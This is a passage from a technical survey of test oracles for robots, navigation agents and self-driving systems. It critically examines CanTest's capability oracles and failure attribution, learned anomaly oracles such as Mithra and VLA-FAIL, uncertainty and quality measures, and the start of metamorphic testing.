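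Other expectations come from the run itself. What an agent should remember depends on what it has passed, and its next action should usually fit its own plan. Such expectations also help locate a fault. If the perception module of a self-driving car places a truck 1 m too far to the left and the planner steers accordingly, the planner has worked correctly. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore evaluates each module of a driving system on the input it received. It compares the predicted movements of other cars with their true movements shifted by the perception error. A planned path is faulty only if it hits an object where the earlier modules expected that object to be. For the control module, it compares the car's actual position and speed with the plan.

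### The four oracles of CanTest

CanTest, a testing tool by Chen and colleagues, compares navigation agents with expected outputs from both an expert and the agent's own execution. It runs in Habitat 3, a simulator of indoor scenes, using scanned buildings with labelled rooms and objects. A language model turns these labels into instructions, such as taking a towel from the bathroom and putting it on the bedroom table. But the listed actions don't include picking anything up, and the success check doesn't cover the towel, so an agent that walked straight to the bedroom table would pass.

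At each time step $t$, CanTest calculates an error for each of the agent's four capabilities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^{\text{perception}}_t &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(d(V_{t,n}, V^{*}_{t,n}) - \text{IoU}(P_{t,n}, P^{*}_{t,n})\Big)\\
\epsilon^{\text{memory}}_t &= 1 - s(M_t,\, V^{*}_{1,\ldots,t-1})\\
\epsilon^{\text{planning}}_t &= 1 - \text{nDTW}(\tau_t,\, \tau^{*}_{t,\ldots,n})\\
\epsilon^{\text{decision}}_t &= 1 - m(D_t,\, D^{\text{plan}}_t)
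\end{aligned}$$

The starred symbols are expected outputs. $V$ stands for object labels, $P$ for bounding boxes, $M$ for the agent's description of what it remembers, $\tau$ for a route and $D$ for an action. A language model scores the distance $d$ between two labels and the similarity $s$ between two descriptions, both from 0 to 1. The match $m$ is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues use one symbol for $d$, $s$ and $m$, but the formulas are consistent with their prompts only if that symbol means a distance in the first line and a similarity elsewhere.

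The expected labels and boxes for perception come from RAM, an image-tagging model. RAM also makes mistakes, and CanTest would count them as the agent's errors. The formula subtracts the overlap (IoU), where one would expect it to use 1 minus the overlap. A perfect match, with a label distance of 0 and an IoU of 1, therefore scores −1, while perfect output scores 0 on the other three measures. Chen and colleagues print the same formula in the conference proceedings.

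The missing 1 doesn't change which of two outputs scores better, but it would matter to a tester who counted only scores above 0 as errors. In the prompt, a bed mistaken for a microwave has a label distance of 0.9. If the box is exact, the score is −0.1, so the mistake passes.

The average may also leave out missed objects. Chen and colleagues define $N$ as the number of objects detected in the current view. If this means objects that the agent detected, an object it missed adds nothing to the error. In one of their examples, the agent stands in front of the mirror it is looking for, fails to recognise it and walks away.

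The memory oracle compares the agent's description with a list of annotations from the route so far. Under the prompt, short summaries are acceptable, but mentioning rooms or objects that are not on the list lowers the score. It is unclear whose route the list comes from, because the paper refers to the historical route and the prompt to the "ground-truth route", which could mean the expert's. If it does, an agent that took another corridor and remembered it correctly would seem to have invented it. Even with the right list, the oracle can't fully separate memory from perception, because an agent can't remember an object it never recognised. Unlike MoDitector, CanTest doesn't correct for earlier errors.

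For planning, a navigation expert with the global map produces a near-optimal route, and CanTest compares the agent's plan with the part of that route from step $t$ onwards. The notation suggests that the expert calculates this route only once, at the start. In that case, if the agent spends ten steps looking around, CanTest compares its plan with a route that begins ten steps further on. Recalculating the route from the agent's current position would avoid this mismatch.

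The decision oracle takes its expected action from the agent's own previous plan. It tests whether the agent follows the plan, not whether the action is good. An agent that follows a bad plan into the wrong room has a decision error of 0 at every step. If it notices the mistake halfway and turns back before making a new plan, its error is 1. This is a reasonable way to locate faults, since the planning oracle tests the plan itself. But a high rate of decision errors does not necessarily mean that an agent makes bad decisions.

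Chen and colleagues don't state how large any of these errors must be to count, and they mention calibrating the thresholds only as future work. MoDitector states its thresholds, so a reader can test them. They are 0.5 for perception, 0.1 for prediction, 0 for planning and 0.05 for control. MoDitector gives nearby objects more weight by multiplying each overlap by $(D - d)/D$, where $d$ is the distance to the object and $D$ is the range of the sensors. For a single car at 60% of that range, even perfect detection gives an error of $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, which is over the 0.5 threshold for perception.

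### Attribution by substitution

Many errors do not cause a failure. Wang and colleagues took 100 driving scenarios that had run normally and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. Errors of up to 10% in the bounding boxes led to a failure in 3% of runs, and errors of up to 50% led to one in 19%. A list of errors therefore doesn't explain a failure. The step-by-step oracles of Valle and colleagues locate the failed step, but that doesn't explain the failure either, because the robot may have failed at that step through bad perception or a bad plan.

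CanTest looks for the responsible error by correcting one output at a time:

1. Run the agent on the task. If it fails, apply the four oracles to every step and list the errors.
2. For each error, return to the step where it occurred and replace the agent's output with the expected one.
3. Let the agent continue from there and check whether it now completes the task.
4. Keep the errors whose correction turned the failure into a success.
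5. Attribute the failure to the earliest of these.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had already defined a decisive error this way for teams of language-model agents in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Three experts read the logs of 184 failures and judged, without rerunning the tasks, which correction would have helped. They were unsure about 15–30% of their annotations. CanTest can instead carry out the correction in a simulator.

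Suppose an agent has 50 steps to reach a bedroom that is 35 steps away. On the way it makes a memory error, forgetting that it has already searched the study and going back in. Later it makes a planning error and takes a long way round. The outcome depends on how many steps each error wastes:

| Wasted by memory error | Wasted by planning error | Total | Memory corrected | Planning corrected | CanTest's attribution |
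|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 57 | 55, fails | 37, succeeds | planning |
| 8 | 14 | 57 | 49, succeeds | 43, succeeds | memory |
| 20 | 20 | 75 | 55, fails | 55, fails | none |

In the top row, CanTest correctly ignores a harmless memory error. In the middle row, correcting either error would have prevented the failure. CanTest attributes the failure to memory because that error came first, although the planning error wasted more steps. Choosing the earliest error is reasonable if it caused the later one, but here the two are independent. In the bottom row, the agent needs both corrections, so a method that makes one correction at a time finds no cause. Chen and colleagues assume that every failure has exactly one responsible capability.

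*EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which robots carry out laboratory experiments, instead attributes a failure to the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. This rule identifies planning as the cause in the top and middle rows and memory in the bottom row, so every failure has a cause. Another option is to correct errors in combination. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes Causal Agent Replay, a method that uses Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among its contributors, to detect errors that matter only together. Testing every combination soon requires many runs, since ten errors have 1,024 combinations.

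People don't always agree on a single cause either. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts annotated 289 logs from teams of software agents. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which step caused the failure, often because they had different ideas of a correct approach, such as whether the agents should have searched the web or written code first. CanTest avoids such disputes by taking the expert's output as correct, which makes its answers consistent but not necessarily right.

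The paper also doesn't explain why CanTest's attributions are spread over all four capabilities. If the expert's complete route replaced the agent's plan at the first step and the agent followed it to the end, nearly every failure would become a success, and planning at step 1 would be the earliest cause of most failures. Perhaps the substituted plan lasts only until the agent plans again, or the threshold excuses most early plans.

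### Would the rerun have succeeded anyway?

Attribution by substitution assumes that without the correction, the agent would have failed again. That is doubtful if the agent behaves at all randomly. Suppose an unchanged rerun succeeds 10% of the time, and a failed rollout contains ten harmless errors, each corrected in its own rerun. The chance that at least one of the ten reruns succeeds by luck is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Treating the earliest successful correction as the cause makes misattribution more likely, because a lucky rerun at step 3 takes precedence over the real cause at step 20.

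Saving and restoring a simulator's state doesn't guarantee a faithful rerun. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on a benchmark for software agents in which tools fail at random. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so the agent added no randomness. They started five copies from each of 24 saved states, and the five always agreed with one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers, and once they saved that too, all the differences disappeared.

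They recommend that anyone who attributes failures by rerunning should also rerun without a correction and report how often the result matches the original. The final outcome of the task was the same in all their reruns, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a study of robot planning, includes a similar check. It restores a saved simulator state to compare alternative actions, and verifies this method by replaying the first set of 16 actions. Chen and colleagues do not report any reruns without a correction, so we can't tell how many of CanTest's attributions are due to luck.

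### What CanTest found

Chen and colleagues evaluated CanTest on three navigation agents, ApexNav, MGDM and Mem2Ego, in four-hour searches. CanTest generates new instructions by changing the target object or room in earlier ones, favouring those that led to failures with large capability errors. It found 23–34% more failures than VLATest, the best of three other test generators. When the researchers added CanTest's oracles and attribution to the other generators, CanTest still found the most failures for every capability of every agent.

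These results show that the search works, but they are weak evidence for the four oracles, because the simulator's success check determines what counts as a failure. The failure counts for each capability are also a poor guide to an agent's weaknesses, because the search evens them out by reducing the weight of any capability that already has many failures.

One comparison supports the view that the memory oracle measures something related to memory. Mem2Ego, whose design centres on a memory for long routes, had fewer memory failures than the other two agents with all four test generators. With CanTest it had 43, compared with 56 for MGDM and 66 for ApexNav.

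### Does a successful repair show that the oracle is right?

Chen and colleagues' own test of the oracles was to repair the failures. They replaced the outputs of the responsible capability with the expected outputs and counted how many tasks then succeeded:

| | Perception | Memory | Planning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApexNav | 84% | 81% | 87% | 95% |
| MGDM | 84% | 82% | 86% | 95% |
| Mem2Ego | 86% | 84% | 90% | 97% |

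The paper concludes that the expected outputs are reliable. However, CanTest had selected these failures because replacing an output had turned them into successes. For each capability, the repair test has exactly as many cases as CanTest had attributed to that capability. If the reruns were repeatable and the repair made the same substitution, the repair success rate would be 100% regardless of the oracles' quality. The table therefore mainly measures how often a replacement that worked once works again, and for memory it failed in nearly one case in five.

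Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rates for perception, memory and planning to early errors spreading to later capabilities. But those errors had spread in the same way when the first substitution succeeded. Randomness in the reruns would explain the lower rates at least as well.

Even a repair that always works doesn't prove that the original output was wrong. An agent in an unfamiliar house might look for the bedroom behind the nearest door, find a bathroom and run out of steps. The expert's route would make this run succeed, because the expert has the map. CanTest would record a planning error, and the repair test would confirm it, although the agent's choice was reasonable.

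MoDitector's repair test has this problem in an extreme form. A failure in this test is a collision, and because there are so many possible plans and control commands, Wang and colleagues use immediate braking as the correct output for both the planning and control modules. The repair rate is 100% for both. But braking in time would prevent most collisions regardless of which module caused them, just as Tuzikov's zero-velocity "repair" satisfied every rule against collisions.

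For perception and prediction, MoDitector's test is more informative than CanTest's. MoDitector attributes a collision to a module only if no other module also exceeded its threshold in the last half second before impact. Because this attribution doesn't rely on substitution, replacing the module's output with the true values provides new information. Doing so prevented 89% of the collisions in both cases. It would be useful to know how often correcting a module that had not exceeded its threshold also prevents the collision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this might happen in some of the cases they excluded.

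CanTest could be tested in the same way, by replacing outputs that its oracles had accepted. If this made nearly as many failed runs succeed as replacing rejected outputs does, the oracles would be adding little. REFLECT, a method for software agents that Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention, includes a repair at the wrong step and a placebo message as controls of this kind.

Human labels would be another option, and Chen and colleagues already have some. To see how varied the failures were, they sorted 100 of CanTest's failures on ApexNav by hand into eight types, such as forgetting or going round in circles, each belonging to one capability. CanTest's failures covered all eight types, and those of the best other generator covered six. Chen and colleagues don't report how often these labels matched CanTest's own attribution, which would have been the most direct test of the method.

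### Experts that can see more than the agent

The agent that tried the nearest door could not have known where the bedroom was. The same problem occurs in imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) uses the term "imitation gap" for the difference between an expert with full information and the best that an agent with partial information can learn from it. In a maze example in *IGDrivSim* (2024), the expert sees the whole maze and goes straight to the goal, so it never demonstrates the exploration the agent needs. An oracle based on such an expert would treat exploration as an error, yet ApexNav, one of the agents Chen and colleagues tested, was designed to explore unfamiliar buildings.

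Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch in driving. They changed PDM-Lite so that it reacts only to what the learning car's sensors could show. The new expert ignores pedestrians behind the car and traffic lights outside the camera's view. It also allows for uncertainty, for example by driving more slowly at night and in heavy rain. The same driving model scored 34.1 on a benchmark of long routes when trained on data from the new expert, up from 22.5 with the old one, although the two experts themselves scored the same. On a benchmark of short routes, the model gained only about 1 point.

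An expert can therefore drive equally well with or without the extra information but be a much better example to learn from without it. The experiment concerned training, not testing, but removing the extra information would also make an oracle fairer. The original PDM-Lite might brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and an oracle based on it would penalize the car for not braking.

For navigation, the equivalent would be a planner with a map of only the rooms and corridors that the agent has seen so far. Several next moves would often be reasonable, such as going through any unexplored door that might lead to a bedroom. Attributing a failure to a particular step could also take into account only what the agent had seen by then. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which analyses failures of software agents, instructs its language model to prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information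 to proceed correctly. CanTest selects the earliest step at which the expert's output would have helped, which can be well before the agent had any evidence of where to go.

The oracle should still use full information to judge whether a run failed, including the bedroom's true position, even if the agent never saw it. Using privileged information is unfair only when the oracle is deciding what the agent should have done at a particular step.

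### When the expert's route is one of many

An expert normally returns a single route, even if others are just as good. In the square counter example, an agent that goes round the bottom instead of the top has an nDTW of 0.45, so CanTest would give its plan an error of 0.55. This doesn't matter if the agent reaches the goal, because CanTest only assigns causes to failures. But if the agent later fails for another reason, the plan is already on the list of errors, and CanTest could name it as the cause if a rerun succeeds by chance.

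One remedy is to have the planner list all the best solutions. For planning problems with discrete actions, the oracle in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) generates every shortest plan and accepts any action that begins one of them. It therefore accepts equally short alternatives, but it still rejects a route one step longer than the shortest.

A planner can also measure how much a route costs the agent without comparing it with another route. Let $L(s)$ be the shortest walking distance from position $s$ to the goal. For a planned route $P$ from $s$ to $s'$, the extra distance is

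$$\text{extra}(P) = \text{length}(P) + L(s') - L(s).$$

The extra distance is $8 + 0 - 8 = 0$ for both routes around the counter. A tester can then set the tolerance at a few extra metres rather than at some difference in the route's shape. This works only if the instruction names a destination rather than a particular route.

The least demanding use of a planner is to check only whether a task is possible, without requiring the agent's route to resemble the planner's. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, which generates many versions of a task and gives each one to the agent and to a search-based planner. If the agent fails and the planner finds a safe solution, AIProbe reports an agent error. If the planner finds none, AIProbe attributes the failure to the environment, for example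 to a pallet that blocks every path through a warehouse.

AIProbe's planner has no map or model of the environment, but it can try actions in the simulator, observe the results and go back. This gives it an advantage over a real robot, which can't always undo its actions. The advantage is harmless here because the planner only has to show that a solution exists. Its search depth is limited, so it could wrongly judge a task with a very long solution to be impossible. CanTest would benefit from a similar check that tasks are solvable, because a language model writes its instructions, and a task that nobody could finish within the step limit would otherwise count as a failure of the agent.

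### Outside the simulator

Chen and colleagues tested CanTest only in simulation and say that transferring the oracles to real buildings is not trivial. They suggest having people label the objects and, if there is no expert with a full map, planning the shortest path on a map reconstructed from what is known of the layout. To keep the work manageable, they would ask people to check only a few important items, such as key objects and a plan's main waypoints, and use the answers to set the thresholds. They also propose training substitute oracles on records of real runs, including demonstrations, human corrections and safety-monitor alarms.

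Some of the four oracles would be harder to transfer than others. The decision oracle needs nothing new, since it compares the agent's action with the agent's own plan. The perception and memory oracles need reliable labels for what the cameras recorded, which people can add afterwards. The planning oracle is harder to transfer because a reconstructed map may omit a locked door or a chair that someone has moved, and the expected route would then lead through it.

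Chen and colleagues expect the central idea, attribution by correcting outputs, to remain applicable. In a real building this may be the hardest part to keep, because CanTest has to return to a step in the middle of a run and continue under the same conditions, once for every error. A tester can carry a robot back to the hallway, but the people there will have moved on and the battery will be lower. Repeating each attempt several times, with and without the correction, would show whether the correction helps on average, but it would require many more runs. The tester could also rebuild the scene in a simulator, but the rebuilt scene would have to reproduce the original failure before a successful correction could be evidence of what caused it.

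The method also needs an agent with separate outputs for perception, memory and planning. A vision-language-action model usually outputs only actions, so a tester could replace only those. Replacing them could show when the run went wrong, but not whether the model had misperceived the scene or planned badly.

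## Learning what normal behaviour looks like from earlier runs

Robots usually log their positions, speeds and commands, so a test team may have thousands of recorded runs before anyone has written a requirement. An oracle can learn from these recordings what a normal run looks like and flag a new run that differs too much from it. The recordings then serve as the prior knowledge $K$, so nobody has to write a formula, choose a reference route or program an expert.

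The step from "unusual" to "wrong" depends on three premises:

1. Most of the recorded runs are correct.
2. The recordings contain every correct way of doing the task, often enough for the oracle to learn it.
3. A faulty run differs from the recorded ones in the quantities that the oracle compares.

An oracle that learns normal behaviour from earlier runs relies on three assumptions: the runs were correct, they cover the correct behaviours the robot may need, and the recorded data would reveal a fault. Consider a kitchen robot that stores bottles. If it usually left the fridge door ajar in the recorded runs, the oracle learns to accept an open door. If it never had to pick up a fallen bottle, the oracle may fail it the first time it does so. If it stores bleach instead of milk, a log of arm movements looks the same as usual, so the oracle can't detect the mistake from that log. Recording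 more runs can cover more correct behaviours, but it can also capture more instances of each rare fault, which the oracle may then learn to accept.

### Clustering whole runs

Afzal (2021), in *Automated Testing of Robotic and Cyberphysical Systems*, developed an oracle of this kind called Mithra. Its main test system was ArduCopter, the part of the open-source ArduPilot software that flies multirotor drones. A user sends a command such as "take off to 4 m", and the software logs altitude, speed and other quantities several times a second. Afzal ran 2,500 random missions in a simulator and cut the logs into one trace per command. Mithra looks for the typical ways in which the drone carries out each command:

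1. It thins out the traces and groups those with a similar shape, using dynamic time warping (DTW).
2. It splits each group by comparing the full traces with a cheaper measure.
3. It merges groups whose typical members have a similar shape.

This leaves 5.5 clusters per command on average. To judge a new trace $\tau$, Mithra finds the cluster $\beta$ whose central trace $c_\beta$ is nearest. If $\mu_\beta$ and $\sigma_\beta$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between the cluster's members and its centre, then

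$$\text{verdict} = \text{fail if } |\beta| < 5 \;\text{ or }\; \text{DTW}(\tau, c_\beta) > \mu_\beta + 1.5\,\sigma_\beta.$$

The first condition treats any cluster with fewer than five traces as a rare fault, so a few faulty recordings do no harm.

Mithra found two clusters for the command to fly to a place and wait there. In one, the drone moves before it hovers, and in the other it hovers where it already is. Both are correct because, according to the manual, the drone should stay where it is if the given coordinates are both zero. An average of all the recordings would have matched neither behaviour.

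By default, Mithra doesn't relate a command's parameters to the flight that follows, so a drone that climbs to 10 m when told to climb to 4 m looks like one correctly taking off to 10 m. Afzal added a signal for the difference between the requested and actual altitude, which normally ends near zero. The signal's definition doesn't include its expected value, but someone still has to know that the two altitudes should be compared.

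### Predicting the next state

Another approach is to predict each moment of a run from the moments before it. The autoregressive system-identification oracle (AR-SI) predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the last $p$ states and the command:

$$\hat{Y}_{i+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{p} A_j\, Y_{i+1-j} + B\,U.$$

$Y_i$ contains the measurements at time $i$, and $U$ contains the command's parameters. The oracle fits the matrices $A_j$ and $B$ to the run it is checking, then fails the run if any prediction error is more than six standard deviations from the mean. AR-SI therefore doesn't learn from earlier runs. It assumes that a working machine moves smoothly, so a jolt suggests a fault.

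Afzal compared Mithra with a reimplementation of AR-SI on 24 ArduCopter bugs. Eleven came from the project's history, and the others were the same faults planted elsewhere in the code. Each mission ran once with the bug and once without it, which gave 233 faulty and 233 correct runs. A second comparison used a model racing car that follows the walls of a track, with 261 runs of each kind. The figures for correct runs below follow from the precision and recall in the thesis:

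| | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mithra, drone | 56% | 19% |
| AR-SI, drone | 39% | 24% |
| Mithra, car | 75% | 14% |
| AR-SI, car | 37% | 35% |

On the car, AR-SI flagged correct runs almost as often as faulty ones, so a flag was little evidence of a fault. Afzal explains that the car usually fails smoothly, gradually following the wrong path. Mithra can detect this because it compares the whole path. But the faulty versions in this test were those that made the car hit an obstacle, so a simple collision check would probably have found them too.

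The drone results may understate what Mithra can do. Afzal designed the missions to expose each bug, but confirmed only that the drone's software had executed the faulty lines. So the drone may have flown normally in some of the 44% of faulty runs that Mithra missed.

The false alarms are a bigger problem in practice. Half of the runs in this test were faulty, whereas the first premise is that faults are rare. If 5% of runs were faulty, Mithra would correctly flag 2.8% of all runs and wrongly flag 18%, so only about one alarm in seven would be real.

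In *Design and Evaluation of Test Oracles for Control-CPS and Reinforcement Learning Software*, Zhang (2026) replaced the weighted sum with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. This oracle does learn from earlier runs. It was trained on 3,000 flights with a released version of ArduCopter that Zhang assumed was well debugged. It predicts the drone's next state from the last ten states and target positions, and fails a run if any prediction error is an outlier.

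On 37 versions of ArduCopter with planted bugs, the transformer missed fewer faulty runs than AR-SI but flagged more correct runs as faulty. Both differences were large, although the difference in wrongly flagged runs was not statistically significant for the versions with three bugs each. When Zhang used the verdicts to locate the faulty code, neither oracle was significantly better. The transformer may therefore be mainly stricter, rather than better at telling faulty runs from correct ones, and a different alarm threshold might give either oracle the other's error rates.

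Predicting one step at a time also makes gradual errors hard to detect. A robot that drifts off course by 1 cm per step is a metre off after 100 steps, but a predictor that receives each new position may never be wrong by more than about 1 cm.

In *Quantum Machine Learning-Based Test Oracle for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Wang, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) present QuReBot, a predictor for a wheeled robot made by PAL Robotics. They want to train it on a stable version of the navigation software and use it to check whether an update has changed how the robot moves. QuReBot passes the robot's recent states through a fixed, random quantum circuit, which they simulated on an ordinary computer. The circuit alone gave useless predictions. Combining it with a small neural network lowered the mean squared error by 15% compared with the network alone, which reduces the typical error by about 8%.

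The study doesn't test whether QuReBot can detect a faulty update, and its predictions may not be accurate enough to do so. Wang and colleagues consider the mean squared errors acceptable because they stayed below 1.8. If positions are in metres, as is usual in robot simulators, a value near that limit means a typical error of 1.3 m in each coordinate. The predictions reach at most half a second ahead, and a robot driving at 1 m/s moves only 0.5 m in that time, so guessing that it hadn't moved would be more accurate than a prediction with an error that large.

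### Unfamiliar scenes and inconsistent plans

Some monitors for self-driving cars check whether the camera image looks familiar instead of checking the motion. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) presents SelfOracle, which can use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. After training on normal driving, the network reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. *DeepGuard* (2021) uses the same principle. For an image with $n$ pixel values $x_i$ and reconstructed values $\hat{x}_i$, the error is typically

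$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2.$$

SelfOracle could detect signs of trouble about 6 seconds before the car misbehaved. According to the paper, the test tracks may partly explain this early warning, because the disturbances on them were designed to increase gradually.

Using such a monitor as a test oracle also assumes that unfamiliar scenes lead to bad driving. The monitor would raise an alarm if a car drove perfectly through its first snowfall, but it might not if a car began to leave its lane on a familiar road, at least until the view changed. The reconstruction error is therefore more useful for warning a safety driver than for judging whether the car drove correctly.

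Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, monitor vision-language-action models with two signals. The first measures how unfamiliar the situation is to the model itself. Just before its output layer, the model represents each action $s$ in a chunk as a list of numbers $f_s$, called features. VLA-FAIL compares these with their mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$ over the demonstrations used to train the model for the task:

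$$\text{feature distance} = \max_s\; (f_s - \mu_s)^{\top}\, \Sigma_s^{-1}\, (f_s - \mu_s).$$

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, in which a deviation counts for more if the features rarely vary in that direction.

The second signal measures how consistent the model's successive plans are. The robot carries out only the first part of each chunk before the model produces another, so the unused part of the old chunk covers the same moments as the start of the new one. VLA-FAIL averages the difference between the two sets of planned gripper positions and divides it by the distance the new plan covers along each axis. A difference of 2 cm scores 0.5 in a 4 cm movement but 0.05 in a 40 cm reach. VLA-FAIL also smooths the score over time, because plans sometimes change even in successful runs. As in CanTest's decision oracle, the expected output comes from the agent's own earlier plan.

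VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its threshold, which Seligmann and colleagues set using successful runs. They tested it on six tasks with a real robot and two models, X-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$. These five results show how much the detection rates vary:

| | Failures found by plan mismatch | Failures found by feature distance | Failures found by either | Successes flagged by either |
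|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, X-VLA | 40% | 96% | 96% | 7% |
| Blocks, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 82% | 3% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 50% | 61% | 69% | 33% |
| Stack T, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 35% | 53% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 17% | 24% | 33% | 0% |

The signals detect different failures. Plan mismatch works well when the robot jerks about, and feature distance works better when the robot repeats the same failed movement. But combining them also combines their false alarms, as in the Drawer result for $\pi_{0.5}$. The thresholds came from only 20 runs per task, so one odd run could make the detector much less sensitive.

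Seligmann and colleagues also ran a much larger test on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes. VLA-FAIL detected 74–99% of failures, depending on the model and the set of tasks, and 48–89% of its alarms were correct. For both models, plan mismatch alone separated failures from successes slightly better than the combination did, averaged over all thresholds, but the combination detected X-VLA's failures considerably earlier.

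### Signals that need no recorded runs

Plan mismatch needs earlier runs only to set its threshold. Other signals also use just the run in progress, and Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, adapted eight measures of uncertainty and five of quality for this purpose. Four of the uncertainty measures use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible action tokens, the units from which it builds an action. The following example compares a model that gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with one that is evenly split between two:

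| Uncertainty measure | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the highest probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 minus the gap between the top two | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| DeepGini, $1 - \sum p_i^2$ | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Entropy, $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$ | 1.03 | 0.69 |

The measures differ on which model is less certain. An even split may also be harmless, for example when the robot could pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right.

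The other uncertainty measures are based on how unsteady the actions are. The simplest averages the change from one action to the next, but this penalises fast, steady movement. A gripper with target positions of 0, 2, 4 and 6 cm changes by 2 cm each time, while one that trembles between 0 and 1 cm changes by only 1 cm. Measuring the change in those changes gives 0 cm for the first gripper and 2 cm for the second, so the trembling gripper is correctly rated as less steady.

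Three experts rated the quality of 908 successful runs by three models on four tasks. Valle and colleagues report that several of the measures correlated moderately to strongly with these ratings, and that some could distinguish successful runs of different quality from failures. These measures can therefore detect when a robot completed a task clumsily, which a success checker can't. But a model's own confidence did not always reflect the quality of its runs. The $\pi_0$ model's confidence was generally high, although the experts judged its performance to be poor. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* also found that such models' confidence did not reliably match how often they succeeded, and proposed two ways to correct the mismatch.

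Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, took measures from studies of human drivers and applied 26 of them to a simulated self-driving car. They asked 63 people to rate the driving in short videos on a five-point scale. The table shows how three of the measures correlated with the average ratings:

| | All tracks | Lake | Jungle | Mountain |
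|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | −0.64 | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.69 |
| Number of line crossings | −0.54 | −0.39 | −0.56 | −0.75 |
| Average steering angle | −0.03 | −0.55 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

The best measure across all tracks combined was the distance from the lane centre, which serves as a reference. The steering angle has no such reference, and its meaning depends on the road. More steering went with lower ratings on the gentle bends of the lake track but higher ratings on the sharp curves of the jungle track. Agreement among the raters was also low, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so no measure could have matched all of them closely.

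Jahangirova and colleagues then built oracles that each combined two to seven measures and tested them on mutants, copies of the driving model with deliberate damage. They left out mutants that crashed or crossed a line, since those are easy to detect. The oracles detected 73–100% of the rest, with false alarms on 0–7% of normal driving. These results are much better than Mithra's, but the task was narrower, because the car only had to stay in its lane on a known track. A mutant counted as detected if its measurements were worse than the original model's, even if a person would not have minded the difference.

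### Three difficult cases

If every recorded run contains the same fault, such as the fridge door left ajar, the oracle might also fail the repaired robot for closing the door. Even a rare fault can be learned as normal. Mithra rejects only clusters with fewer than five traces, so it can accept a fault that recurs in the same form as few as five times among thousands of flights. Afzal argues that developers of mature software quickly notice frequent faults. That is plausible for ArduPilot, which runs on more than a million vehicles, but less so for a new robot.

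Rare but correct behaviour causes the opposite error, a false alarm. A drone with an empty battery may correctly refuse to fly to the requested point, but Mithra will probably fail it if the recordings contain fewer than five such refusals. AR-SI may fail a robot that brakes hard for a child, because it detects jolts such as sudden braking. Afzal also tested a bug that made the drone skip a point on a curved path, a type of path that users seldom request. With a stricter threshold, Mithra detected nine of the ten faulty flights, but the reported accuracy implies that it also failed about half of the ten correct ones. Afzal suggests that false alarms can at least show developers which functions need more testing. That justifies having someone review the flagged runs, but not failing them automatically.

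The hardest case is a robot that confidently does the wrong thing. Suppose it is told to put a bottle in the fridge but puts it in the cupboard, as it correctly did in hundreds of earlier runs with a different instruction. The scene is familiar, the movement is smooth, successive plans agree and the model may assign high probabilities to its actions. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that ignores its instruction or confidently stops. A success checker that tests whether the bottle is in the fridge would catch the mistake. To do the same, a learned oracle would have to compare the run with earlier runs of the same instruction. Mithra does this for ten fixed commands, but a household robot also has to follow new instructions, for which there are no earlier runs.

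## Checking relations between answers when no correct answer is known

When an instruction is new, a tester can run the robot again on a related task and compare the two movements. If the robot makes exactly the same movement for "put the bottle in the fridge" and "put the bottle in the cupboard", the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct movement for either.

This is metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998. The usual example is a program that computes sines. Few people know the sine of 1.234, but $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$ for every $x$, so the program should return the same value for 1.234 and for $\pi - 1.234$, or about 1.908. If the two outputs differ by more than a rounding error, the program is faulty. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing learned control policies, writes such a rule, called a metamorphic relation, as

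$$r_i(x, y) \Rightarrow r_o(P(x), P(y)).$$

$P$ is the program, $r_i$ relates the two inputs (here $y = \pi - x$) and $r_o$ relates the two outputs (here they must be equal). If the relation is true, a violation proves that something is wrong. But outputs can satisfy the relation and still be wrong. For example, a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies the sine relation.

For a robot, the tester could mirror a room. Let $M$ swap left and right, both in the room and in the words of the instruction. A navigation agent should then take the mirrored route:

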